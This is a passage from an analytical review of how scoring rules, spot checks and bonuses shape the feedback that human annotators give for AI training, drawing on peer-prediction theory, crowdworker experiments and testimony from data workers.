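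With more than two labels, scoring that subtracts chance agreement can still reward misreporting. Suppose two people grade answers from 1 to 5, and one often gives a 1 where the other gives a 2. If both agree to report a 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2, these near misses become matches. Because the near misses were already more common than chance, subtracting chance agreement takes back only part of the gain. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, looked for this pattern in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades were free of the problem, and none of those with four or five grades were.

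Their solution, the Correlated Agreement rule, gives full credit for any pair of labels that occur together more often than chance. For labels $i$ and $j$, the test is whether

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

is positive, where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that one annotator's label is $i$ and the other's is $j$. A 1 and a 2 now count as a match, so graders gain nothing by merging them. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategy pays more than honest reporting, and that strategies that ignore the item always pay less.

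The rule can fail to reward fine distinctions. If two labels tend to occur with exactly the same set of other labels, as "ape" and "monkey" might, an annotator earns the same from either. Roughly half of the 104 course questions in the data had such pairs. If "misleading for some patients" and "could be clearer" formed one in an annotation project, the pharmacist would earn the same from either label, so the extra minutes needed to choose the more accurate one would be unpaid.

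### Agreement on cheap signals

These guarantees depend on each annotator having only one piece of information about each item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that people can see many things about an item, some of them at a glance. In their main example, students grading one another's essays can read each essay closely or just look at its length, formatting and grammatical errors.

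In Gao and colleagues' model, annotators can obtain two signals about each item. The high-quality signal is a careful judgement, which takes effort, and annotators who obtain it still sometimes disagree. The low-quality signal takes no effort and looks the same to everyone. In the extreme case they analyse, it has no connection with quality. They consider rules that a platform can use without knowing in advance how annotators' judgements will be distributed, because platforms rarely know this.

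They prove that no such rule can guarantee that careful work is the best equilibrium for annotators. In the simplest case, a signal that takes little effort to observe produces the same pattern of agreement as careful judgements. The platform sees only the reports, so it has to pay the same for both. Careful judgements take more effort, so every annotator is better off if they all report the easy signal. More generally, whichever kind of information a rule pays best, there could be a job in which that information is easy to get and the platform wants something else.

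Suppose half of all careful reports are "good" and half are "bad", and two careful annotators match 80% of the time. (In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, this means that each is right about 89% of the time.) By chance they would match half the time, so careful work earns

$$0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$$

before the cost of effort. If everyone instead reports "good" for the longer half of the answers and "bad" for the shorter half, they always match on the same item and match half the time on different items. They earn

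$$1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not the reward for answers that vary with length. The reward for length-based answers can grow with the number of labels. For $k$ equally common labels, it is $1 - 1/k$, or 0.8 on a five-point scale.

The proof shows that every rule has a bad case, but not that every job is one. In this example, reporting an easily spotted feature earns more than careful work only if the feature is present in roughly 18% to 82% of items. Annotators who reported "bad" only for the 5% of answers with a typo would earn about 0.1, compared with 0.3 for careful work. Shnayder and colleagues show more generally that annotators have no reason to switch if careful judgement pays more than reporting any other feature could.

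The comparisons used in RLHF seem especially vulnerable to annotators agreeing on a rule that ignores quality. When an annotator sees two answers side by side, one is almost always longer, and if the platform shuffles them, the longer one will be on the left about half the time. Annotators can therefore all agree by choosing the longer answer, which takes almost no effort and splits their choices about evenly between left and right.

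### Comparison with a trusted evaluator

Gao and colleagues propose instead to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. An annotator's pay depends on agreement with the evaluator for checked items and is a flat amount for all others. Pay no longer depends on other annotators' reports, so annotators gain nothing by coordinating.

Careful work becomes the best choice once its advantage on checked items covers the effort. If $p$ is the share of items checked, $y_c$ and $y_s$ are the expected rewards on a checked item for careful work and for the cheap signal, and $c$ is the cost of effort per item, the minimum share satisfies

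$$p\,(y_c - y_s) = c$$

Suppose the evaluator agrees with careful annotators as often as those annotators agree with each other, and the platform again subtracts chance agreement. Careful work then earns 0.3 on a checked item, while following the length rule earns nothing. If the effort of judging carefully is equivalent to losing 0.03 per item, the platform needs to check 10% of items.

It might seem that paying for peer agreement on the unchecked items, instead of a flat amount, would reduce the number of checks. It increases it. On unchecked items, careful work now earns 0.3 and the length rule 0.5. For everyone to be better off working carefully than going by length, the platform needs

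$$0.3p + 0.3(1-p) - 0.03 \ge 0.5(1-p)$$

which requires checks on at least 46% of items. To make a lone careful annotator better off in a crowd that goes by length, it would have to check about 66%. Gao and colleagues prove a general version for all the rules of this type that they knew of, including those of Faltings, Dasgupta and Ghosh, and Shnayder: adding peer agreement never lowers the required number of checks. Hence their subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

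The result depends on a demanding standard, because Gao and colleagues ask how many checks it takes to make careful work the most attractive equilibrium. If annotators are already careful and expect each other to be, careful work pays under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule without any checks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to the subtitle on related grounds in *Spot Check Equivalence*, and ask instead how much a platform must pay in total to get a given level of effort. They cite earlier work in which peer prediction did about as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided effort was already reasonably high. But they assume that annotators honestly report what they observe, which rules out a switch to length. The two results are compatible, and the choice between peer prediction and spot checks depends on how likely that switch is.

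Researchers also disagree about cost. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checking as very wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the platform nothing, as with grades or points, and try to minimise only the number of checks. In the example above, the platform could check only 5% of items and double the reward on those, but more of each annotator's pay would depend on luck. A few checks can make careful work pay better on average, even if they are too few to identify who was careful. Liu and colleagues found that that can take hundreds of checks.

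The trusted evaluator may also miss the problem, which is a more serious difficulty for nuanced corrections. Gao and colleagues assume that trusted reports are unbiased and that careful work matches them better than the low-effort signal does. Both assumptions can fail when the reviewer is a generalist reading about kidneys. Suppose the reviewer would notice the dosing problem 30% of the time, and the platform pays $1 for plain agreement. On a checked item, the pharmacist earns 30 cents on average by reporting the problem and 70 cents by saying nothing. If the reviewer reports errors on only 5% of items, subtracting chance agreement makes reporting pay more than saying nothing, since 30% is well above 5%. But if the reviewer never notices such problems, reporting them pays less than saying nothing under either rule, and checking more items increases the loss.

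Flat pay limits the damage. With 10% of items checked, the 40-cent penalty for reporting the problem averages 4 cents an item, compared with 60 cents when the platform scores every item by output agreement with peers. A pharmacist who cares about the patients might well accept the 4-cent loss. But the scheme gives no financial reason to look for the problem, and a pharmacist who learns what the reviewer overlooks has the same incentive as Prendergast's yes-man to report what the reviewer expects.

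### A rich impression and two labels

The rules so far treat an annotator's opinion as one of the labels on the form. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens when people have finer impressions than the form allows. In its model, each person's impression of an item is a number, and the person reports "high" if it is above a threshold and "low" otherwise. The platform announces the threshold, as a teacher might explain what counts as a good essay.

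The main example concerns output agreement. Each impression is the sum of the item's true quality and the annotator's own error, both drawn from bell curves with an average of 0 and the same spread. Suppose annotators are supposed to report "high" when their impression is above 0.1, and one annotator's impression is 0.11. About half of any impression is error, so the annotator's best guess of a peer's impression is 0.055, which is below the threshold. The peer has about a 48% chance of reporting "high", so the annotator is slightly more likely to match the peer by reporting "low", even though the annotator and the platform agree about what the labels mean.

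People with impressions just above 0.1 therefore start to report "low", which raises the effective threshold to, say, 0.13. Those just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch. Frongillo and colleagues show that the threshold keeps rising until everyone reports "low" about everything. If it starts below 0, it falls until everyone reports "high". A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small error in setting it starts the drift. The standard analysis hides this problem because it allows only two possible impressions, in which case honest reporting would be an equilibrium.

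Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse but causes a different distortion. Suppose the platform wants annotators to call an answer "excellent" only if their impression of it is above 1, as about 24% of impressions are. An annotator whose impression is almost exactly 1 thinks a peer has about a 34% chance of calling the same answer "excellent". Because that is above the usual 24%, reporting "excellent" raises their expected pay, and annotators just below the threshold start to report it too. The threshold falls until annotators call half of all answers "excellent", and settles there. The platform still learns something about quality but no longer controls what the label means.

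Under this rule, borderline annotators overuse the rare label, whereas under output agreement they stop using it. If the label is "contains a serious error", overuse would bury the pharmacist's warning among minor complaints, and disuse would suppress it. Neither result holds for every distribution of impressions. When impressions form two well-separated groups, such as clearly sound and clearly dangerous answers, even output agreement can support a stable threshold between them.

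As a remedy, Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for more detail and simplifying it afterwards. With four labels and credit for adjacent ones, the bell-curve example has stable thresholds at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The developer can then count only the top label as "excellent", which covers roughly 30% of answers. The developer can choose among three cut-off points instead of one, but still cannot place them freely. Developers who collect graded preferences and later reduce them to a binary choice already follow half of this procedure, but the result also depends on paying by Correlated Agreement.

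### Annotators who cannot communicate

Under output agreement, a pharmacist who suspects that most peers will miss the dosing problem has a reason to keep quiet about it, even if every other annotator is careful and honest. This decision requires no coordination, so the loss of expert reports is a more robust prediction than an equilibrium in which everyone goes by length, which may seem unlikely among strangers who never meet. The prediction could still fail if experts overestimate what others notice, or if they never learn how their reports were scored.

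Judging by an easy signal such as length pays off only if enough annotators do it. In the numerical example, an annotator who goes by length in a careful crowd earns nothing, because length is unrelated to careful judgement. Let $\lambda$ be the share of peers who already go by length. After subtracting 0.03 per item for effort, as before, careful work earns $0.3(1-\lambda) - 0.03$, while going by length earns $0.5\lambda$. The two are equal when $\lambda$ is about 34%. Annotators earn more from careful work below that share and more from going by length above it. Either behaviour can therefore sustain itself, and the theory does not predict which one a platform will get.

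Annotators could reach the tipping point without planning to coordinate. Some skim because they are tired or badly paid, and skimmers tend to notice the same things. Annotators can also learn which features count from guidelines and feedback on rejected work. In Frongillo and colleagues' model, people near the threshold adjust to how others have been reporting, without any coordination. But a job offers many signals that take little effort to find, and annotators who follow different ones will not match. Gao and colleagues note that participants in peer prediction experiments reported honestly in several studies but settled on uninformative answers in another.

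Chatbots make accidental coordination easier. Two annotators who paste the same item into the same chatbot will often get similar answers, and those answers vary from item to item, so subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the reward for matching. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Unlike length, a chatbot's answer may be useful feedback, and it might catch the dosing problem. But if a pharmacist submits that answer, the developer doesn't get the independent judgement they paid for.

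The same paper proposes a form of Correlated Agreement that scores annotators conditional on an outside source, such as a language model's own answer to the item, so that it rewards only agreement the source does not already account for. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) describes an earlier method based on the same principle as a partial solution to the cheap-signal problem. Conditioning on a chatbot's answer would in principle shift pay from safe corrections that the chatbot could make to problems that it misses, provided that some peers notice them too. This approach avoids Gao and colleagues' impossibility result by giving the platform extra information, so it works only for cheap signals that the platform has thought to measure. Length is easy to measure, but annotators may also share a habit that nobody at the platform has noticed.

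## Experiments with paid annotators

Theory predicts that annotators will favour corrections that are quick to make and that other people will accept. Experiments with paid workers have tested parts of this prediction. Most measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so they are better evidence of how hard annotators work than of which problems they choose to report.

### Making corrections take more work

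Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. Each participant checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every screen showed a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from the table, and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, which let them choose the errors. They varied three things at random, giving eight groups:

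- Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- Half saw three correct figures at the start, and half saw three wrong ones.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

The results come from the last seven tables, four of which contained an error. Participants who had to enter a replacement value made fewer corrections. They missed more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). When Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics, the difference in corrections remained but the difference in accuracy disappeared.

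People make fewer corrections when each one takes more work, although Beck and colleagues describe the tendency as weak. This supports the theory's claim about effort. It doesn't show that having fewer corrections hurts the developer, because the extra work discouraged mistaken corrections at least as much as good ones.

The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy or on the number of corrections. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The bonus averaged 7.5 pence per person, about 4% of the base pay, so the result is weak evidence about annotators whose income depends on a score.

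The errors in the experiment also varied widely in difficulty. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions to count. Another table had a correct figure, but recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it.

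These differences reflect what participants could see, and nothing suggests they were holding anything back. But if a platform had scored the same work by majority vote, the 31% who caught the conceptual error and the 21% who accepted the correct figure would have lost marks for being right. The second case also shows that a correction requiring expertise can be popular and wrong, since 79% of participants "corrected" a figure that was already correct.

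Beck and colleagues report the catch rates for all participants combined. Because they assigned the bonus at random, their data could also show whether it changed which kinds of errors people caught. With about 1,390 participants in each half, a comparison on a single conceptual error could detect a difference of roughly five percentage points. This comparison would test only the bonus's effect on effort, because the bonus depended on agreement with expert labels and so a correct but unpopular correction counted in the participant's favour.

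### Staying below the threshold or leaving

An acceptance threshold can alter the feedback a developer receives by changing how annotators work or by leading some of them to leave. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) looked for both effects among 1,134 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Each task asked 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase, such as "the zebras have stripes", correctly described part of a picture. Three of the 58 were golden questions with obvious answers. One golden question paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 golden questions they had answered correctly. The researchers set the acceptance threshold at 96% for some workers and 70% for others. They rejected a task if the worker's rating was below the threshold, unless the worker had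 answered all three golden questions in that task correctly. About half the workers could see their rating, while the rest learned only whether each task had passed.

Workers' average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and neither the threshold (p = 0.45) nor its visibility (p = 0.13) had a statistically significant effect. Workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%, which is evidence against the idea that annotators do only as much as the score requires. But the workers could choose only how carefully to answer each question, not what to report, so they could not swap a difficult correction for an easy one.

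The threshold had a much larger effect on who stayed. Of the 267 workers who started under the visible 96% threshold, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. Under the visible 70% threshold, almost all those who fell below kept working, and many brought their rating back above 96%.

A typical worker did fewer tasks when the 96% threshold was visible than when it was hidden. Yet the two groups of 267 workers completed almost the same number of tasks, 2,702 with the threshold visible and 2,630 with it hidden, presumably because the workers who stayed did more. A developer who monitored only the volume of work and its average accuracy would not have noticed that fewer people were doing it.

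When annotators leave, the share of nuanced corrections can fall even if no one who stays works differently. Suppose a project has 20 specialists, 40% of whose corrections are nuanced, and 80 generalists, 5% of whose corrections are. If everyone makes the same number of corrections, 12% of the total are nuanced. Now suppose a reviewer rejects so many of the specialists' corrections that 15 specialists leave. The share falls to about 7%, but comparing each remaining annotator's work before and after the departures would show no change.

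Hata and colleagues' experiment does not show that specialists leave, because its golden questions were obvious and the threshold should mainly have driven out careless people. It probably drove out some ordinary workers too. In a pilot study, the median worker was 95.5% accurate. Someone with that accuracy will make at least two mistakes in 30 questions about 39% of the time, and two mistakes were enough to fall below the 96% threshold.

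Hata and colleagues also studied work that people had done over several months for a large dataset of pictures. Workers wrote short descriptions of parts of each picture, or questions and answers about it, and other workers voted on whether these were correct. People who wrote descriptions for at least 100 tasks were 97.9% accurate at the start and 96.6% at the end. Over the same period, workers' writing became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. About 7% of those writing descriptions, and 2% of those writing questions, settled into phrases general enough to fit almost any picture.

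These general phrases resemble safe corrections. They are true, take little effort to write and pass a vote on accuracy as easily as a specific description would. Voters also often marked some of the more interesting questions as incorrect. These questions began with "why" or "when", such as "why is the man angry?", and were often ambiguous. But most workers changed very little, and because all of them faced the same kind of vote, there is no comparison group to show that the vote caused the repetition. Boredom or habit could have caused it instead.

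### Scoring annotators on clear cases

Liu and colleagues, who proposed choosing golden questions with a reward model, also tested such questions on 90 annotators from Prolific. They showed each annotator nine pairs of answers to sensitive prompts and asked which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and annotators who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. These two pairs looked like the rest to 45 of the annotators, while the other 45 saw them with an instruction to choose a particular answer, as attention checks in surveys often do.

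Annotators who got both disguised golden questions right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the instructed version, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions seem better at identifying careful annotators, but the evidence is weak. The accuracy gap was 11.1 points with the disguised questions and 7.0 with the instructed ones, and that 4.1-point difference is less than a third of a question per annotator. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

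Liu and colleagues' coin-flip model shows how much clear cases help. Let $\theta$ be the share of comparisons that an annotator judges carefully instead of flipping a coin, and let $q$ be the share of careful people who choose the accepted answer on a golden question. The chance that the annotator chooses it too is

$$P(\text{match}) = \theta q + \frac{1-\theta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \theta\left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

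If careful people split evenly, $q$ is 0.5 and the annotator matches half the time, whatever $\theta$ is. If $q$ is 0.99, five questions can distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who always flips a coin, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. If $q$ is 0.6, this takes about 270 questions.

All nine questions in the experiment were clear cases. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if a reward model gave a probability above 0.9 to the one that earlier annotators had chosen. The two golden questions were the pairs with the highest probabilities, above 0.9999. Keeping only clear cases made sense because the researchers needed to know which answers were right, but it meant that neither the test nor the measure of quality included a contested comparison.

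The task left annotators little room to use expertise. In one of the seven pairs, a user asks how to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One answer says there is no legal way, while the other mentions works in the public domain. An annotator who knew copyright law would see that the first answer is misleading, but the form only let them mark which answer was safer.

Annotators who are careful on clear cases may often be skilled on contested ones too. If so, a developer who selects annotators by golden questions will get both qualities. Testing this would require contested items whose answers a panel of specialists had agreed on.

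### Bonuses for accuracy

Bonuses can improve work when trying harder produces better results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. The base pay was $0.50, and some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more planted mistakes on average than those who were not offered a bonus (p = 0.042).

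Giving workers the extra dollar unconditionally also raised the average by 1.3. Ho and colleagues think this is because workers on flat pay already act as though their pay depends on quality. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject work, which costs the worker the fee and damages their approval rating. To test the idea, the researchers promised some workers the base pay if they found just one mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it (p = 0.015).

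If workers on flat pay fear rejection, any comparison between a bonus and flat pay is between a strong scoring scheme and a weak one, and it may understate the effect of scoring. The participants without a bonus in Beck and colleagues' study may have had the same fear.

Every planted mistake was a misspelling, about the safest kind of mistake to correct. Ho and colleagues show that paying for safe corrections produces more of them. They did not count other problems, such as false statements or confusing sentences, so their results cannot show whether workers gave those less attention.

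Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. They call such tasks effort-responsive. Correcting spelling is a good example, because a second reading will usually turn up more mistakes. Correcting the conceptual errors in Beck and colleagues' study may be less effort-responsive, since rereading a table won't teach anyone the accounting rules. If so, a bonus could add safe corrections without reducing the number of nuanced ones. The nuanced share would fall, but the developer would lose nothing, so an experiment on displacement should report the number of each kind of correction as well as their proportions.

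The size of the bonus matters too. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen social and financial schemes on a task of classifying a website's content, and most made little difference. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. In their own proofreading experiments, small bonuses also had little or no effect, while larger ones worked across a wide range of thresholds.

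However, a large bonus may improve accuracy only slightly. For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2024), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not accessible to wheelchair users. They offered half of them £3 on top of £4.50 if at least 8 out of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct. This group averaged 80.1% accuracy, against 78.2% for the others, and took 27% longer over each photograph.

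The instructions had a much larger effect. Annotators with detailed rules, such as a requirement that ramps have a handrail, were 85.6% accurate. Those with only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help, were 74.9% accurate. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for annotators with the detailed rules.

Part of this gap may reflect how closely annotators agreed with the checker. One of the researchers had labelled the photographs in advance, using the detailed rules. An annotator who saw only the general standard might reasonably judge a gentle ramp without a handrail to be accessible, and the researchers would count that as a mistake. At the average accuracy of each group, an annotator with the general standard had about a 52% chance of earning the bonus, and one with the rules about 84%. Clear rules raise scores partly because annotators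 learn from them which judgements the checker will accept. They are also usually good for annotators and developers, and the annotators here found them more helpful.

### Paying people to match each other

Four of Shaw and colleagues' schemes tied pay to performance. According to Ho and colleagues, only one of these, which punished workers for disagreeing with other workers, changed performance significantly. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes Shaw and colleagues as naming another front-runner, the Bayesian Truth Serum. This rule asks people to give their own answers and predict other people's, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

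Punishing disagreement can therefore improve accuracy, although concern about safe corrections might lead one to expect the opposite. The result fits the theory of output agreement, in which such pay rewards honesty as long as workers expect careful peers to see what they see.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) studied people who already had the information and only had to decide whether to report it. Nearly 2,000 players recruited from Mechanical Turk played a game about Halloween. In each round, the players visited a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears in unknown proportions. Each player privately received one kind and then told a clown which. The clown could not check, and the instructions made clear that players could claim either. Players received $1 plus their average reward per round, over 20 or 30 rounds.

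| Players | Reward in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.50 for matching another player on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears, $0.10 or $0.30 for no match | Everyone claimed M&M's in about 46% of games by the end |
| 3 | $1.50 for any match, $0.10 for no match | Everyone claimed gummy bears in 36% of games by the end |
| 4 | Most for being one of exactly three who agree, less if all four agree | No game became fully honest, and more than half the players reported almost at random |
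| 4 | As above, but only $0.15 if all four agree | No game became fully honest |
| 1 | $0.90 whatever the player claimed | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

In the first two versions, no more than about 5% of games ended with everyone reporting honestly. Paying less for unanimous reports stopped players from all claiming the same sweet but did not make them honest. Players could not talk to each other but coordinated by watching a summary of earlier claims.

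In the second version, the two sweets paid the same, yet players converged on gummy bears, which they had a 55% chance of receiving. Their exit survey answers showed that they did this deliberately once they realised that other players were more likely to have gummy bears. A pharmacist who withholds a nuanced correction about the dosing problem because most peers will have missed it is reasoning the same way.

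Players on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule. Honesty also took no effort in this game, whereas an annotator has to read an answer carefully before having anything to report, and flat pay gives no financial reason to do that. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may be better suited to work where honest reporting takes much more effort than strategic reporting.

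Faltings, Pu and colleagues object in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) that a repeated game is far from normal annotation work. Their experiment used a more ordinary task and came closer to testing whether a score makes people give the expected answer. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. The researchers falsely told some workers that such pictures contained 60 devices on average, and compared several ways of paying them.

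The matching bonus added 4 cents to a 1-cent payment when a worker's count was within one of another worker's. A simplified version of the Peer Truth Serum paid 6 cents for a match away from the suggested number but only 1 cent for a match close to it. The table shows the difference between the workers' average count and the true number.

| Payment | Error with no suggestion | Error after the suggestion of 60 |
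|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Bonus for matching | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| Peer Truth Serum | Not tested | 0.80 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 |

The matching bonus did not pull workers' counts towards 60, as it should have if it encouraged them to give the expected answer. The error was smaller than under flat pay, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for unexpected matches, reduced the error further. It did significantly better than flat pay (p = 0.009), but its advantage over plain matching was less certain (p = 0.06).

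There are reasons to be cautious about this result. When Faltings and colleagues cut the flat payment from 5 cents to 1, the error after the suggestion fell to 2.84, so paying less did slightly better than the matching bonus. They also ran each payment rule in separate batches instead of assigning workers to rules at random, so different people may have taken part in each. They measured the error of the average count, which means high and low counts could cancel out. Finally, a worker who counted carefully had good reason to expect similar counts from other careful workers, but a pharmacist has less reason to expect other careful annotators to make the same point about the kidneys.

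The Bayesian Truth Serum did worst here, even though Faltings and colleagues used the same wording as Shaw and colleagues, who had found it among the best. More than a quarter of the workers given it found the task difficult, compared with 9% of the others. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* (2015) found that screening and training annotators improved their work more than the Bayesian Truth Serum did. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 payment rules meant to encourage honesty and found the evidence for their effects limited and generally weak. One reason is that most of the rules are too complex to explain to participants. Annotators who don't understand how a score works cannot respond to its incentives, whether those would improve their feedback or narrow it.

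### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied score-based pay and measured which kinds of corrections annotators gave. Researchers could use the studies above to design one.

Researchers could write answers to medical questions and plant two problems in each, such as a wrong year and misleading dosing advice. A panel of specialists would confirm that both problems were real and rate how much each mattered. The researchers would then recruit pharmacists to write corrections and assign each pharmacist at random to one of four arrangements.

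| Pay | Who checks the corrections |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed fee | Nobody |
| Fee for each accepted correction | A generalist |
| Bonus if at least 80% of corrections are accepted | A generalist |
| Bonus if at least 80% of corrections are accepted | A specialist |

The experiment has to guarantee the fee in the first row explicitly, because Ho and colleagues found that workers otherwise behave as if someone will grade them. The pharmacists would also need to know whether a generalist or a specialist was checking their work. If they reported fewer dosing problems under the threshold with a generalist than with a specialist, it would probably be because they expected the generalist to reject them. A drop in these reports under the fee for each accepted correction would be harder to interpret, because a pharmacist might leave out a dosing problem either to save time or because a generalist might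 not accept it. Recording how long each correction took would help to distinguish between these reasons.

A low count of dosing corrections could also mean the pharmacists had missed the problem. After the scored work, the researchers could pay everyone a small fixed fee to list anything else they had noticed. A pharmacist who mentioned the kidneys only then would have seen the problem but left it out of the scored work. The work should also run over several sessions, so the researchers can record who leaves and what kind of corrections they had been making.

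The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose each pharmacist reviewed ten answers, and those on guaranteed pay reported 40% of the dosing problems. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results on different answers, about 130 pharmacists in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The experiment would need about 520 pharmacists in all, and paying each for one hour at $150 would cost about $78,000. A developer that already employs annotators could run a simpler version for much less by changing the pay rule for a randomly chosen half of them and having specialists classify the corrections.

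## What annotation workers and their employers report

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence about annotators' reasons is what they and their employers say. Reporters, a union and academic researchers have interviewed annotators. Most interviewees rated chatbot answers and search results, or labelled images, and few earned close to $150 an hour.

Workers who explain why their feedback fell short often describe several pressures at once. Suppose a pharmacist critiques an answer about a medicine but leaves out a dosing problem. A reviewer may have marked down similar comments before, the timer may allow only five minutes, or the guidelines may ask only about tone and checkable facts. The developer receives the same critique in each case, but scoring caused the omission only if the pharmacist was trying to avoid a low score. A new pay rule would not change the time limit or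 the guidelines.

### Scores and reviewers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025), by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, contains some of the most direct testimony about scores. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, whose members include raters at GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google's AI projects. TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the survey on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. Respondents therefore chose to take part, and people with complaints had more reason to do so. The union also had an interest in the results, and in its *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president presents them as a reason for data workers to organise.

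Only 14% of respondents said that the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. These answers total 100%, so the survey apparently had no option for people who found the metrics mostly clear, and it may overstate the confusion. Unclear metrics may still discourage nuanced corrections, because annotators who know only that rejections can hurt their standing may avoid anything a reviewer could dispute.

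A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without it marked their work down, much as in the case of the pharmacist and the generalist reviewer. The worker could appeal, but managers often advised people to raise their average by doing more good work instead. This advice is sensible if the score is an average over many tasks, because a few rejections then matter less. An annotator who follows it by adding easy corrections lowers the share of their corrections that are nuanced, even though they make as many nuanced ones as before. The worker did not say whether the experience changed what they reported.

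Other respondents had to meet strict accuracy thresholds. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described one of 97%, based on guidelines that did not cover the range of answers raters saw. About 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension.

Workers can also avoid strict reviewers. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many customers accept only people with very high approval rates. About 36% of respondents said a customer's own record of approving work influenced whether they started a task. This is consistent with the experiment in which a visible 96% threshold drove people away. A customer who rejects many disputed answers may therefore lose some annotators before they submit anything.

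In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with ten raters of Google's AI. One described "consensus meetings", in which raters who had disagreed about a task had to settle on an answer. The rater said the more domineering person got the other to change their rating. Such meetings give raters a reason to avoid disputed judgements even if their pay doesn't depend on it, because they would have to defend them in an argument. The meetings don't necessarily favour safe corrections, since the rater with the more nuanced view may be the more forceful one. But they do hide disagreement, so the developer may mistake two matching ratings for independent opinions.

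Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many sources of data it uses to measure how well its systems work. It said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a rater who gave in at a consensus meeting did not directly train a model to prefer the wrong answer. The rating could still affect a model indirectly, because a company that measures its systems badly may choose the worse of two versions.

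The evidence about GlobalLogic comes from a fairly small group of people. The Nation (2025), an American magazine, had reported on the same workforce that May, and both it and the Guardian quoted the rater Rachael Sawyer. GlobalLogic was also one of the largest employers in the union's survey. Agreement between these accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected witnesses.

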